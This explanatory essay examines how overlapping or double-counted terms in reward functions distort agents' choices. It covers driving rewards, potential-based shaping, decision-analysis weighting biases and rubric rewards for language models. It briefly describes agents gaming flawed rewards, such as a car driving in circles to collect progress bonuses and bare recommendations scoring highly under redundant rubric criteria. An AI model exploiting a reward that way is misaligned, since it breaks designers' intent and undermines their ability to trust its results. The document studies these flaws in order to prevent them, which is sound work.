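The designer would rather the car hit the barrier, which does 25 units of total harm, than scrape the other car, which does 28. The reward function assigns these outcomes penalties of 45 and 34, so the agent scrapes the other car. This choice reduces damage to its own car by 14 units but increases harm to other people by 17. The designer never decided that the car should protect itself by harming others more. That preference came from adding a penalty for repairs to a penalty for collisions, though each was sensible on its own.

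### When a double count reverses a choice

Call the barrier option A and the other car option B. Counting everything once, A is better by 3 points. Counting the car's own damage a second time subtracts another 14 points from A relative to B, because A does 14 more units of that damage. The choice reverses because 14 is more than 3. In general, an overlap makes the agent switch from the better option to the worse one when

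extra weight × difference in the duplicated outcome > advantage of the better option

A partial overlap can also reverse the choice. If insurance paid three-quarters of the bill for any crash, the repair penalty would include only a quarter of the damage. The extra weight would then be 0.25, and 0.25 × 14 is 3.5, which is still enough.

The same reasoning works when several totals are wrong at once. Write G* for the return under the intended weights, Wⱼ* for the intended weight of outcome j, and oⱼ for the amount of that outcome. Then

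G(A) − G(B) = G*(A) − G*(B) + Σⱼ (Wⱼ − Wⱼ*) × (oⱼ(A) − oⱼ(B))

In the example, this comes to 3 + (−2 + 1) × (20 − 6) = −11, which is the difference between −45 and −34. An attribute is missing when Wⱼ is zero.

Double counting is usually a milder error than omission. Suppose scraping the other car would also injure its driver, raising the harm to others from 22 to 60. The penalty for that option is now 66 if own damage is counted once and 72 if it is counted twice. The agent hits the barrier, because the penalty for that is only 45 even with the double count. When own damage counts twice and every outcome carries a penalty, the agent can't choose an option whose true penalty is more than twice that of the best one, because double counting never lowers an option's penalty and at most doubles the best option's. An agent whose reward omitted harm to others would have no such limit, and would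 injure any number of people to avoid minor damage to its own car.

Knox and colleagues point out that sacrificing one outcome for another isn't a fault in itself. A penalty for fuel could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but if fuel has the right weight, this should almost never happen, because avoiding a collision is worth so much more than the fuel. An agent that optimises correctly weighted outcomes may give up some of one to get more of another, but it never lowers the total by doing so. If an outcome is counted twice, the agent may make trades that do lower the total, even though every term still measures something the designer cares about.

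It also changes which risks the agent will take. To find how many crashes a reward function tolerates, Knox and colleagues solve for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(staying parked) = p × G(successful trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose staying parked is worth nothing, a successful trip is worth $10, and a crash does $25,000 of damage to the car and $24,990 of harm to others. A crash then costs $49,990, and the trip is worth making if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 5,000. If the reward function counts the damage to the car twice, the limit drops to 1 in 7,500. At a risk of 1 in 6,000, the car would then stay parked when its designer wanted it to make the trip.

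Counting an outcome twice can help when its weight is too low, as the collision penalty was in most of the published driving rewards. But the penalty in the roundabout reward was more than 60 times too small, so doubling it would have made little difference.

### When overlap does no harm

Omitting an outcome does systematic harm only when that outcome competes with a rewarded one, and double counting has a similar limit. Suppose the car could also stop on a grass verge, with 6 units of damage to itself and 5 to others. The total is 11 if damage to the car is counted once and 17 if it is counted twice, and the verge is the best option either way. When the best option also does the least damage to the car, no extra weight on that damage can make another option look better.

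In ordinary driving, the double count usually doesn't affect the car's choices, because keeping its distance and braking early protects both the car and everyone else. It affects them when protecting one party means putting another at greater risk. These situations are rare in test drives, so a designer could watch the car for a long time without noticing the double count.

Overlap is also harmless if the designer has chosen the weights with the totals in mind. This is easy when one of the overlapping terms measures nothing else, since the designer can reduce its weight. In the collision example, however, each penalty also measures something else. The collision penalty's weight is the total weight on harm to others, the repair penalty's weight is the total weight on wear, and the sum of the two is the total weight on the car's own damage. Halving the repair penalty would reduce the total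 for own damage from 2 to 1.5, but it would also reduce the total for wear from 1 to 0.5. The designer can't set three totals independently with two weights, so the overlap is harmless only if the designer wants the car's own damage to count exactly as much as the other two outcomes combined.

### Extra reward that cancels over the whole run

The remaining harmless case is a term that duplicates another at each step but adds the same total to every trajectory. Such terms are used mainly in reward shaping.

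Suppose a car earns 1,000 points for reaching a destination 1,000 metres away and nothing otherwise. An untrained car that moves mostly at random may never arrive, and so never receive a reward to learn from. The designer therefore adds a bonus of 1 point for every metre the car gets closer. The car must get closer to arrive, so the two rewards overlap.

If the bonus ignores movement away from the destination, the car can exploit it by driving in circles. Each lap of a circle 20 metres across takes the car 20 metres closer and then 20 metres farther away, and earns it 20 points. Driving straight to the destination earns 2,000 points, including 1,000 for arriving. After 101 laps, the car has earned more than that by circling, and it can continue for as long as the run lasts. Knox and colleagues describe this as a common loophole, where an agent keeps collecting reward for progress without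 reaching its goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state s a *potential*, Φ(s), which can be any number but usually reflects how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, a, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Let the potential be the number of metres by which the car has reduced its distance to the destination, and ignore discounting for the moment, so that γ is 1. The car now gains 20 points on one half of the circle and loses 20 on the other.

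With discounting, the extra rewards over a run of T steps add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the bonuses are summed, the potentials of all states between the first and last cancel. The same cancellation made CARLA's sidewalk penalty ineffective, but here it is useful because the designer doesn't want the bonus to affect the final ranking of trajectories. The starting potential, Φ(s₀), is the same for every trajectory that begins in the same place. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, the sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the final potential term to zero, as long as the potential is bounded. The car gains points as it approaches the destination and loses them when the run ends, so the only points that distinguish one trajectory from another are those for arriving.

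The discount factor in the formula is easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but the learning algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. If the car takes ten steps to get 20 metres closer and ten more to move away again, then, valued at the start of the lap, the gain is worth 19.1 points and the loss 17.3. Circling again produces a net gain, though a much smaller one than before.

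The other is the potential at the end of a run. If the designer doesn't reset it to zero, a car that crashes halfway keeps 500 points for its progress. CARLA's reward has this property, which is why crashing halfway scored so much better than staying parked. If the CARLA team had rewarded arrival and used progress only as shaping, with a potential of zero at the end of every run, a crashed car would have kept none of its points for progress.

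*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse. Unless the designer assumes more about the environment, any change that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy look best, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, isn't potential-based, but it does no harm if the designer knows the road has only one lane. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes that leave the best policies the same.

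The guarantee covers which policies are best, not which policy an agent has learned when training stops. Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, their current estimates of the return that will follow each action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as leaving the reward alone and using the potential to set the initial Q-values. The potential is thus a first guess about which states are valuable. A good guess speeds up learning, and the agent can unlearn a bad one with enough experience.

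Few designers of driving rewards seem to have used this method. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight clearly included shaping. None of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the reward for outcomes or discussed whether the shaping left the best policies unchanged. Across the wider survey, designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles, not changing lanes, or steering straight at all times.

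These habits often make a crash less likely, so rewarding them adds weight to safety on top of any collision penalty. Unlike a potential-based bonus, this extra weight doesn't cancel out. The habits are also imperfect substitutes for safety. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the designers reported that their cars didn't take the best line, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

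### Double counting in decision analysis

Decision analysts have dealt with overlapping attributes for decades. *Decision analysis* is a set of methods for splitting a decision into smaller questions and combining the answers. Goodwin and Wright (2004), in *Decision Analysis for Management Judgment*, introduce it with the example of a manager who is thinking of leaving a secure job to become a consultant. The manager wants income, security, satisfaction and freedom, and no option is best for all four.

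The manager's spouse prefers the current job because it pays enough for a large house in a pleasant neighbourhood and a private school for the children. These are good reasons, but a list that gave separate weights to the salary, the house and the school would count much of the salary twice, because the salary pays for the other two. That alone could make the current job win. The overlap is hard to spot because a house and a salary are different things. The salary needs its own weight only if the family values it beyond what it buys, which only the family can judge.

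The standard 1976 textbook that grew out of the manuscript *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) calls for a set of attributes that is *complete*, so that it covers everything important, and *non-redundant*, so that no effect counts twice. In practice, these requirements are hard to satisfy together, because someone who fears leaving something out will add attributes, and each new attribute may overlap with the others.

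The same problem arises on a larger scale in country rankings. The OECD handbook's simplest case was a pair of perfectly correlated indicators whose weights add up. With dozens of indicators, a compiler can give one outcome a large combined weight without choosing any weights. *Weights*, a chapter on constructing an index of inclusive growth, considers weighting the index's 27 indicators equally. The drawback is that some indicators may be correlated because they share a cause, so combining them could count it twice. If nine of the 27 measured aspects of household income, income would make up a third of the index simply because there was more data about it. The chapter points out that even "unweighted" indicators have implicit weights. The same is true of the terms in many driving rewards, which designers add up without explicit weights.

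### How splitting an attribute changes its weight

One way to avoid double counting is to split a broad attribute into narrower ones that don't overlap. But people may then give the narrow attributes too much weight in total, which has the same effect on the agent as measuring the outcome twice.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether people give an objective more weight when it is divided into more attributes. They used *value trees*, diagrams in which broad objectives branch into more specific attributes. Each tree had the same three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. When subjects weighted the attributes, they gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree that were described in more detail. An objective's combined weight should have stayed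 the same, because dividing it into more parts doesn't make it more important.

Weber and colleagues found this bias with several methods of eliciting weights. It was somewhat weaker when they derived the weights from people's overall judgments of the options than when people weighted each attribute separately. This difference is relevant to reward functions because a designer who writes a weighted sum by hand weights each attribute separately, while someone who compares whole drives judges them overall. Weber and colleagues suggest that people overweight the detailed parts because the details make them more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

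*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers another explanation. People may start by dividing the weight equally among the listed attributes, then adjust it towards their actual opinion, but not far enough. In an invented example, a designer believes that safety deserves 30 per cent of the weight, with the rest going to travel time and comfort. With three attributes, the equal share is 33.3 per cent, and a designer who adjusts only halfway gives safety 31.7 per cent. If the designer instead splits safety into harm to passengers, harm to other people and damage to property, and puts all five attributes in one list, the three safety attributes start with a combined 60 per cent. Adjusting halfway brings this down to 45 per cent. Safety's weight has risen by almost half, although the designer's opinion about it hasn't changed.

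If this explanation is right, the order of the questions should matter. A designer who first divides the weight among safety, travel time and comfort, and then divides safety's share among its parts, would give safety 31.7 per cent in both cases.

Later work makes it harder to predict what an individual designer will do. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) argue that the average weights of a large group should not be used to infer a bias in individuals. Averages tend towards equal weights even when individuals disagree strongly. For example, if one person gives two attributes 90 and 10 per cent and another gives them 10 and 90, the average is 50 and 50, though neither person chose those weights. If the average weights of five attributes are all close to 20 per cent, an objective with three of those attributes will get about 60 per cent on average,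 whether or not any one person overweights it.

Splitting an attribute can even reduce its weight, and the experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found changes in both directions. One proposed cause is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how much more they care about one than another. Suppose a designer ranks safety first, comfort second and travel time third, and gives them 3, 2 and 1 points, so safety gets half of the total. The designer then splits safety into harm to people and damage to property, and gives the four attributes 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Safety's share rises to 70 per cent if its two parts rank first and second, but if they rank third and fourth, because each seems less important than safety as a whole, its share falls to 30 per cent.

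These experiments asked people to weight attributes in value trees, not to write reward functions, so the effects may not carry over. But the tasks are similar, and most of the designers of driving reward functions whom Knox and colleagues contacted had chosen their weights by hand. A designer can check for the problem by adding up the weights of all the parts that came from one broad outcome and comparing the total with the weight that outcome should have had before it was split.

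## Finding and removing overlap in hand-written rewards

In the table of terms and outcomes, overlap appears as a column with more than one entry. A designer can fill in the columns by listing, for each term, what would have to happen on the road to change its value. This is harder than it sounds, because a term's name may suggest an outcome it doesn't measure, and things other than the terms can also affect the return.

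### Following a crash through the reward function

A designer can also start from an event, such as a crash, and list every way it affects the return. Knox and colleagues calculated the returns of a successful drive and of one that crashes halfway. The difference is the number of points the crash subtracts. The table breaks down this difference for three published reward functions, without discounting.

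| Reward function | Collision term | Lane term | Reward lost for the rest of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 10 | 1 | 612.5 |
| CARLA | 0.00002 | 2 | 500 |
| CIRL | 100 | 1,000 | 18,000 |

The lane figures are based on the assumptions that the car leaves its lane as it crashes and that in CIRL it spends one second in the opposite lane.

The largest loss in each row occurs because a crash ends the run, so the car earns nothing for the remaining distance. This works like a second collision penalty, but its size depends on where the car crashes, not on how much harm the crash does. In the roundabout task, a crash in the first metre loses about 1,200 points of future reward, and a crash in the last metre loses about 10. With a reward for arrival and potential-based shaping for progress, every crash would lose the same amount.

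The lane terms are harder to judge. A CIRL car that rear-ends another car without leaving its lane gets no lane penalty, so the lane term doesn't measure crashes themselves. Knox and colleagues classify the opposite-lane penalties in CARLA and CIRL as reward shaping, because staying out of the opposite lane is a way to drive well. If the designer included the penalty only because cars in the wrong lane tend to crash, it adds to the weight that the collision term already gives safety. If crossing the line also matters as a traffic offence, the penalty measures a separate outcome. The designer therefore has to write down why each term is there, as well as what changes it.

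### Adding up terms with misleading names

Two terms in the roundabout reward seem to overlap, since both appear to favour a short trip. Every tenth of a second, the car earns points equal to its speed in metres per second, up to a speed of 5. It also loses 0.1 points, a penalty meant to encourage it to reach the goal quickly.

The table gives each term's total over a completed 100-metre route at two speeds. The totals follow from the formula in Knox and colleagues' article, but the article doesn't list them.

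| | At 5 m/s | At 2.5 m/s | Advantage of the faster trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Step charge | −20 | −40 | 20 |
| Speed term, discounted | 790 | 634 | 156 |
| Step charge, discounted | −15.8 | −25.4 | 9.6 |

Like the racing game's simplest reward, the undiscounted speed term gives the same total for a route at either speed, here 10 points per metre. Only the step penalty favours finishing sooner, so the two terms don't overlap.

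The learning algorithm, however, discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision, and the car made a decision every 0.4 seconds. With that discount, the faster car gains from the speed term because its points arrive sooner, so the speed term and the step charge now both encourage haste. The step charge is meant to do this, but it supplies only about 6 per cent of the incentive. If the trained car hurried too much, reducing the step charge would hardly help, but raising the discount factor to 0.999 would cut the advantage the speed term gives the faster car from 156 points to about 24.

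The speed term rewards distance at low speeds, but it discourages speeding above 5 metres per second. Its full formula is min(v, 10 − v), where v is the speed, so a car at 8 metres per second earns only 2 points per step. Over the same 100 metres, it collects 250 points instead of 1,000.

A 2019 reward function for highway driving has a speed term that measures time. At each step the car earns (v − 40)/40 points, where v is between 40 and 80 kilometres per hour. If there are 30 steps per second, as Knox and colleagues assume, the car earns 1,350 points per kilometre at 80 kilometres per hour, 900 at 60 and none at 40. The v/40 part adds 2,700 points per kilometre at any speed, and the rest subtracts 1 point per step. The term therefore rewards distance and penalises time, so a designer who added another per-step penalty would count time twice.

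A constant can also reward delay. A 2020 system for city driving earns a bonus for keeping away from other vehicles, and earns it in full when none is within 20 metres. Knox and colleagues calculate that this comes to 7.5 points per second on an empty road. Over a one-kilometre trip at 60 kilometres per hour, the agent collects 450 points from the bonus but only 100 for reaching the goal. It can choose a lower target speed, and at 30 kilometres per hour it would collect 900 from the bonus.

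The same reward function has three terms that penalise standing still. If the target speed is 60 kilometres per hour and the car doesn't move for the full 360 seconds, it loses about 6,001 points for missing the target speed, 360 for covering no distance and 50 for running out of time. It also earns 2,700 points for keeping its distance from other vehicles, which partly offsets these penalties. The designer could fix this by subtracting the full bonus from the vehicle-distance term at every step. The car would then earn nothing from that term on an empty road, lose points for coming close to another vehicle, and no longer collect extra reward just for taking longer.

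### Measuring how much each term drives decisions

Adding up terms shows how they rank whole trips, but not which term made the agent brake at a particular moment. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a way to find out. *Value decomposition* splits the Q-value, the agent's estimate of the return that will follow an action, into a separate estimate for each term:

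Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Qᵢ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total the agent can expect from attribute i if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The estimates add up because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The neural network now produces one estimate for each term instead of a single estimate, and the agent still chooses its actions by their sum.

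Learning a separate estimate for each reward term is harder than learning one for the total. MacGlashan and colleagues compared their method with the soft actor-critic algorithm on eight simulated control tasks, and their first version did significantly worse. Soft actor-critic keeps two sets of estimates and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating. Taking the lower estimate separately for each term made the total too low, so they took all the estimates from whichever set had the lower total. They also changed the training method so that learning about one term interfered less with learning about another. The final version scored slightly better overall than soft actor-critic, although its scores varied more.

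They then defined the *influence* of a term as how much removing it would change the agent's next adjustment to its action:

Iᵢ = λ × ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Q₋ᵢ is the total estimate without term i, ∇ₐ is its slope as the action changes, and λ is a fixed step size. A term's share is its influence divided by the sum of all the influences.

A term can add many points to the return and still have little influence if it adds about the same number whatever the agent does. Without discounting, the roundabout's speed term adds about the same total over a completed route at any speed the agent chooses between 2.5 and 5 metres per second.

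MacGlashan and colleagues tried the metric on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task with nine reward terms. The shaping terms for position, angle and velocity had a large influence throughout training, which suggested that the agent might be relying on them too much. Several other terms never had much influence, and the paper suggests they might be unnecessary or need more attention.

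A designer shouldn't delete a term just because its average influence is low. In another task, a two-legged robot walked over obstacles, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. During one run, the forward reward had more influence than the penalty except at two points, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it could no longer move forward and stood still to avoid falling. A penalty for a rare disaster may matter only in a few moments, and an average over the whole run can hide them.

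The metric was more useful for explaining why the robot made little progress early in training. At first, the penalty for falling had the most influence, and the robot often stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Over ten trials, this significantly increased the distance the robot walked early in training. The result supports Knox and colleagues' suggestion that designers start with a small collision penalty and raise it as the car improves.

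Influence doesn't identify redundant terms, though. Subtracting Q₋ᵢ from Q leaves only wᵢQᵢ, so the formula measures the slope of one term regardless of what the others measure. Suppose a car is deciding how hard to brake. The travel-time term has a slope of 6 against braking, and the collision and repair penalties each have a slope of 3 in favour. Their shares of influence are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. These shares would be the same whether the two penalties were exact copies or measured entirely different outcomes.

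The direction of each slope shows which change of action a term favours. If two terms favour the same change in nearly every state, the designer has a reason to compare what they measure. But terms that measure separate outcomes, such as fuel and comfort, can also do this in ordinary traffic.

The estimates describe only what the agent expects under its current policy, so they don't show what it would learn to do if the designer removed a term and trained it again. They can also be wrong. In Lunar Lander, some estimates for the crash penalty rose above zero, although a crash can never earn points.

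### Separating or deleting the shared part

Knox and colleagues suggest fixing redundant attributes by either moving the shared part into its own attribute or deleting it from all but one attribute. In their example, a collision penalty and a repair penalty both include crash damage to the car itself. Assuming every outcome should have a weight of −1, the table shows the total weights after each fix and after two cruder deletions.

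| Reward function | Crash damage to the car itself | Harm to others | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both original penalties | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Crash damage moved into its own term | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Crash damage deleted from the collision penalty | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Whole repair penalty deleted | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Whole collision penalty deleted | −1 | 0 | −1 |

To remove the overlap, Knox and colleagues would first divide the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects outside the car, and repair costs for the car itself. They would then drop the repair costs, because the repair penalty already includes them.

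Both fixes produce the right totals, but only one lets the designer change the weight on crash damage separately later. Suppose the designer decides that crash damage should have a weight of 1.5 because a damaged car can't carry passengers. If crash damage has its own term, changing that term's weight is enough. If it is part of the repair penalty, raising the penalty's weight also raises the weight on wear. Deleting the separate crash term is simpler when one weight is right for both, as it would be if the reward counted repair bills in dollars.

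Deleting a whole penalty replaces a redundant attribute with a missing one. Without the repair penalty, the car has no reason to spare its tyres and brakes. Without the collision penalty, harm to others has no weight, and the car in the earlier example would still scrape the other car to avoid the barrier. This second mistake is hard to notice in testing because the car would still avoid most crashes to prevent damage to itself, but it would treat hitting a pedestrian as no worse than that damage.

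Testing deletions one at a time can also be misleading. Suppose the designer removes the collision penalty, retrains the car and sees no change, then restores that penalty, removes the repair penalty and again sees no change. The car may still need one of the two, because each penalty could have been preventing crashes while the other was absent.

Sometimes the available measurements aren't enough to separate overlapping attributes. Let d be crash damage to the car, h harm to others and u wear, all in the same unit. The collision attribute measures d + h, and the repair attribute measures d + u. Subtracting the second from the first gives h − u, and no combination of the two gives d alone. The designer needs a third measurement. If other people's claims after a crash gave a reliable value for h, subtracting it from the collision attribute would give d, and subtracting d from the repair attribute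 would give u.

Published driving rewards seldom use such detailed measurements. CARLA's collision term uses a single damage figure. LeTS-Drive bases its penalty on the speed at impact, and a higher speed increases both the damage to the car and the harm to whatever it hits. CIRL subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, so the penalty depends on what the car hit but not how hard. Repair bills can be just as ambiguous, since a bill for a new tyre may not show whether a crash or months of hard cornering ruined the old one.

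A designer could avoid counting crash damage twice by replacing the repair attribute with an estimate of wear based on how the car brakes and corners. Crash damage would then appear only in the collision penalty. The estimate might be less accurate than the repair bills, so the designer would have to decide whether that error is worse than the double count.

### Keeping an overlap on purpose

A designer can also keep an overlap and choose weights that make the totals right. CIRL's two collision penalties don't overlap, because each collision falls into only one category. Subtracting 50 points for any collision and another 50 if the car hits a vehicle or a pedestrian would give the same returns. Both terms would then count collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, but the agent would behave identically.

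Such layers may be useful when nobody can define the bad outcome precisely. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained to race in a realistic PlayStation game. Their reward function was designed to make them competitive while following racing's rules of sportsmanship, which the paper describes as important but under-specified. According to the newsletter article *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, drivers may bump each other, but the line between a harmless bump and one that gives the offender an advantage is thin and subjective. In official competitions, a human referee decides. A designer can replace the referee with a penalty for each collision, but has to tune it.

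Suppose a designer has two automatic checks for unfair contact, one that uses the cars' positions and another trained on referees' past decisions. Each misses 20 per cent of unfair contacts, and their mistakes are independent. With only one check and a penalty of 10 points, the average penalty for an unfair contact is 8 points, but one contact in five has no penalty. With both checks and a penalty of 5 points each, the average is still 8, but only one contact in 25 has no penalty. (These numbers are invented.)

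This makes it harder for the agent to gain from a weakness in one check. The benefit depends on the checks making different mistakes, because a second check that misses the same contacts as the first adds no protection. It also depends on setting the weights together. If the designer gave each check the full 10 points, the average penalty would be 16, and the agent might become too cautious to overtake. Anyone who later tunes one penalty by trial and error has to adjust the other to keep the total the same.

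## Overlapping and missing criteria in rubrics for language models

No formula defines a good essay or sound medical advice, so designers who train language models to write them often use a *rubric*, a list of written criteria for each prompt. A second language model, the *judge*, checks whether an answer meets each criterion. Each criterion works as an attribute with its own weight, so a rubric can leave out an outcome or count it twice, just as a reward function for driving can.

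### From written criteria to a reward

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use a standard calculation. The judge reads answer y to prompt x and returns a verdict sₖ for each criterion k, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ

During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in the experiments). GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's *advantage*, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A criterion that all 16 answers meet therefore has no effect on that training step.

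Suppose the prompt asks whether a library should stay open later, and the rubric has five criteria with equal weights:

1. Explains a benefit of longer hours.
2. Explains a drawback of longer hours.
3. Makes a recommendation.
4. Takes a clear position on the proposal.
5. Tells the library what to do.

The sentence "The library should stay open later" meets the last three criteria, so the recommendation alone determines 60 per cent of the score. An answer containing only that sentence scores 60 per cent, while one that explains a benefit and a drawback but makes no recommendation scores 40. If the designer wanted the benefit, the drawback and the recommendation to count equally, the scores should have been 33 and 67. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a bare recommendation beats a more informative answer because it satisfies three overlapping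 criteria.

### Telling a repeat from a related check

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), retitled *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* in its revised version, classifies the ways a rubric can fail. It calls criteria redundant if two or more of them "substantially evaluate the same underlying requirement", so that the same behaviour earns or loses points more than once.

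Two tests can identify redundant criteria in a rubric. The main one, the *additional-signal test*, checks whether separate criteria give different information about the answer or reward the same property again. In the *remove-one test*, the designer imagines deleting a criterion. The criterion is redundant if deleting it would change only how the points are divided, and not what the rubric evaluates. An essay rubric with 5 points for "clear writing", 5 for "clarity of prose" and 5 for "writing is easy to understand" fails both tests.

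Qi and colleagues make an exception for prerequisites. Code can't pass its tests unless it compiles, but "compiles" and "passes tests" aren't redundant, because they measure different things. Suppose compiling earns 2 points and passing the tests earns 5. A program that doesn't compile gets 0, one that compiles but fails the tests gets 2, and one that passes gets 7. Without the criterion for compiling, the first two programs would both get 0, so the criterion adds information. The designer should still check the totals, because a program that doesn't compile loses all 7 points, not only the 2 for compiling.

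A prerequisite can be hard to distinguish from a repeat. Qi and colleagues also count a criterion as redundant if another one fully includes it, and in a sense "passes tests" includes "compiles". The difference is whether the designer values the intermediate step. Code that compiles but fails its tests is often a useful start, whereas few people would value an essay for having "clear writing" without "clarity of prose".

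### How common redundancy is, and how well anyone can detect it

Qi and colleagues developed their categories from 85 rubrics written by people or language models. They report redundant criteria in 26.3 per cent of the human-written rubrics and 23.3 per cent of the model-written ones. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 19 and 30 rubrics, where one rubric changes the rate by 3 to 5 points, so the two rates are practically the same.

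Pairs of human annotators gave the same answer about redundancy 87 per cent of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Automatic detection was less reliable. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the definitions and asked it to label 50 rubrics that experts had also labelled. Its F1 score for redundancy was 0.64. F1 combines the share of flagged rubrics that are redundant with the share of redundant rubrics that the detector flags. Three indirect signals, such as how often different judges prefer the same answer when they use the rubric, scored between 0.43 and 0.47. If a quarter of the rubrics are redundant, a detector that flags every rubric scores 0.40, so these signals were nearly useless for detecting redundancy.

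In the revised version, Qi and colleagues deliberately introduced eight kinds of fault into 60 expert-written rubrics. To create redundancy, they added paraphrases of existing criteria. They then trained a simple classifier to identify which fault they had introduced, using 17 measurements of each rubric. It was right 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for a language model asked directly and 12.5 per cent for guessing. One measurement, a redundancy score, rose only when the fault was added paraphrases. It rose no further when they added more, so it can show that a rubric has overlap but not how much.

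These results are probably better than a designer could achieve in practice, because the researchers compared each damaged rubric with its clean original. The clearest sign of redundancy was an average increase of 7.3 criteria, which a designer with only one version of the rubric couldn't see.

### Changing the weights

Yang, Pan and colleagues leave every criterion in place and change the weights. A language model reads the prompt and two criteria at a time, and decides which is more important or that neither is. It judges each pair in both orders, and the method records a tie if the two judgments disagree. The results fill a table in which the entry for criteria i and j is

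aᵢⱼ = α if i is more important, 1/α if j is, and 1 for a tie

where α is a fixed number above 1. The weights come from the table's principal eigenvector. If all the judgments fit together, this gives a criterion α times the weight of any criterion that it beat. If they are too inconsistent (for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the model compares every pair again with its earlier judgments and reasons in view.

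They tested the weights on six sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Their method picked the better answer more often than equal weights did on all six, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. On RubricBench, for example, accuracy rose from 77.1 to 79.5 per cent. They chose α and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the results, although accuracy changed little once α was at least 2.

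The new weights also helped in training. Before training, the language model Qwen2.5-7B had a win rate of 51.9 per cent on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Training on rubrics raised it to 56.2 per cent with equal weights and to 59.8 per cent with the new weights.

The method doesn't reliably correct double counting, though. Near-copies tie with each other, so the method gives them equal weights instead of reducing their combined weight. If the comparison model considers all five library criteria equally important, every entry in the table is 1 and the recommendation keeps its 60 per cent. If it considers the benefit and the drawback each more important than any version of the recommendation, and α is 2, the weights are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 : 1 : 1. The recommendation's share falls to 43 per cent, and the more informative answer wins. The method fixes the ranking in this case because the repeated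 criteria were less important individually, not because they were repeats. (These figures follow from the method's formula but aren't in the paper.)

The strongest competing method in the comparison, RRD-WU, lowers the weights of criteria whose verdicts are correlated. It came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of the pairwise method on all six benchmarks. The two methods address different errors, so a designer could in principle combine them. However, RRD-WU may also reduce the weight of separate requirements that good answers tend to meet together.

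Having experts set the weights doesn't fully solve the problem either. Qi and colleagues compared the weights in their 60 expert-written rubrics with ratings of each criterion's necessity from a panel of five expert personas played by a language model. They could calculate a correlation for 48 of the rubrics, and it was negative for 10, meaning that criteria the panel considered less necessary tended to have higher weights. The panel could be wrong too, but this much disagreement is a reason to check experts' weights.

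### Is repetition an error or evidence?

The system in *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes a repeated criterion only if its wording is identical to that of an earlier one. It asks a language model to write criteria in five roles: a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. Each role writes three to seven criteria and weights each from 1 to 3. The system then pools the criteria and removes exact duplicates, leaving the weight of the first copy unchanged.

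Fu and colleagues give two reasons for keeping paraphrases. Merging them would require another judgment by a language model, which could introduce its own bias. Also, if several roles independently emphasise similar criteria, their agreement may show that the point is important, and merging the criteria would weaken that emphasis.

The second reason conflicts with the definition in *RIFT*. If five people independently listed accuracy as a requirement, it would be reasonable to give accuracy more weight than a requirement that only one of them listed. Deleting four of the five criteria would lose the evidence that all five people listed it. But under Qi and colleagues' definition, keeping all five is an error, because an accurate answer earns credit five times for one property.

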